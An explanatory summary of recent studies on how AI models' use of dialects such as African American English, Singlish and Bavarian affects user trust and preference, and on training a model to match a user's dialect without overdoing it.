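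In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 speakers of African American English watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could accept an assistant's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. One assistant wrote in standard English and the other in African American English. Participants relied more on the assistant that used standard English, trusted it more, and found it more satisfying and less frustrating, although the researchers had expected the dialect to increase trust.

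That assistant used the dialect without being asked and on a factual task, which may be when users want it least. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans about seven situations. Most preferred either mainstream English or an option to switch. They favoured mainstream English for completing emails and were more open to a model automatically matching their dialect in text messages. In a separate task, 228 Black Americans judged model-written dialect to be about as authentic as transcribed interviews, and didn't find it mocking. The models in that task had examples of real speech to imitate, which an ordinary chat doesn't provide.

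How authentic a dialect seems also depends on which variety of it the reader speaks. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), 76 Bavarian speakers gave AI-written answers mixed ratings, and people from Upper Bavaria rated them higher than people from Lower Bavaria. When Oh and colleagues asked native speakers of several Englishes how an assistant should sound, one objection to the more dialectal replies was that they were too informal.

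Spoken replies may be different. According to *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026), early studies found that users preferred agents who shared their linguistic background and judged them more expert. Later work found that the effect depends on the listener and the setting, and that a very human-like accent can reduce trust in an agent if it then performs badly.

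Training a model to match its users' dialect automatically is possible but easy to overdo. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on pairs of replies in which the preferred one was always in African American English or Singlish. The training had a clear effect only when these made up a third of all the training pairs, the largest share tested. The model then used dialect features in replies to people who had written in standard English, and its Singlish replies contained up to nine times as many such features as the users' own messages. When the researchers also penalised excessive dialect and dialect that the user hadn't used, the model matched users more closely, with no detectable spillover into replies to standard English.

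A setting that lets users choose is closer to what Sandoval and colleagues' participants asked for, and it may not need retraining. Kou and colleagues found that, by default, the open model OLMo 2 7B used features of African American English at about 1% of the rate in authentic text. When asked to reply in the user's variety, it used them at 57% of that rate. Citing earlier work, they caution that asking a model to imitate a dialect also makes its replies more stereotyped.
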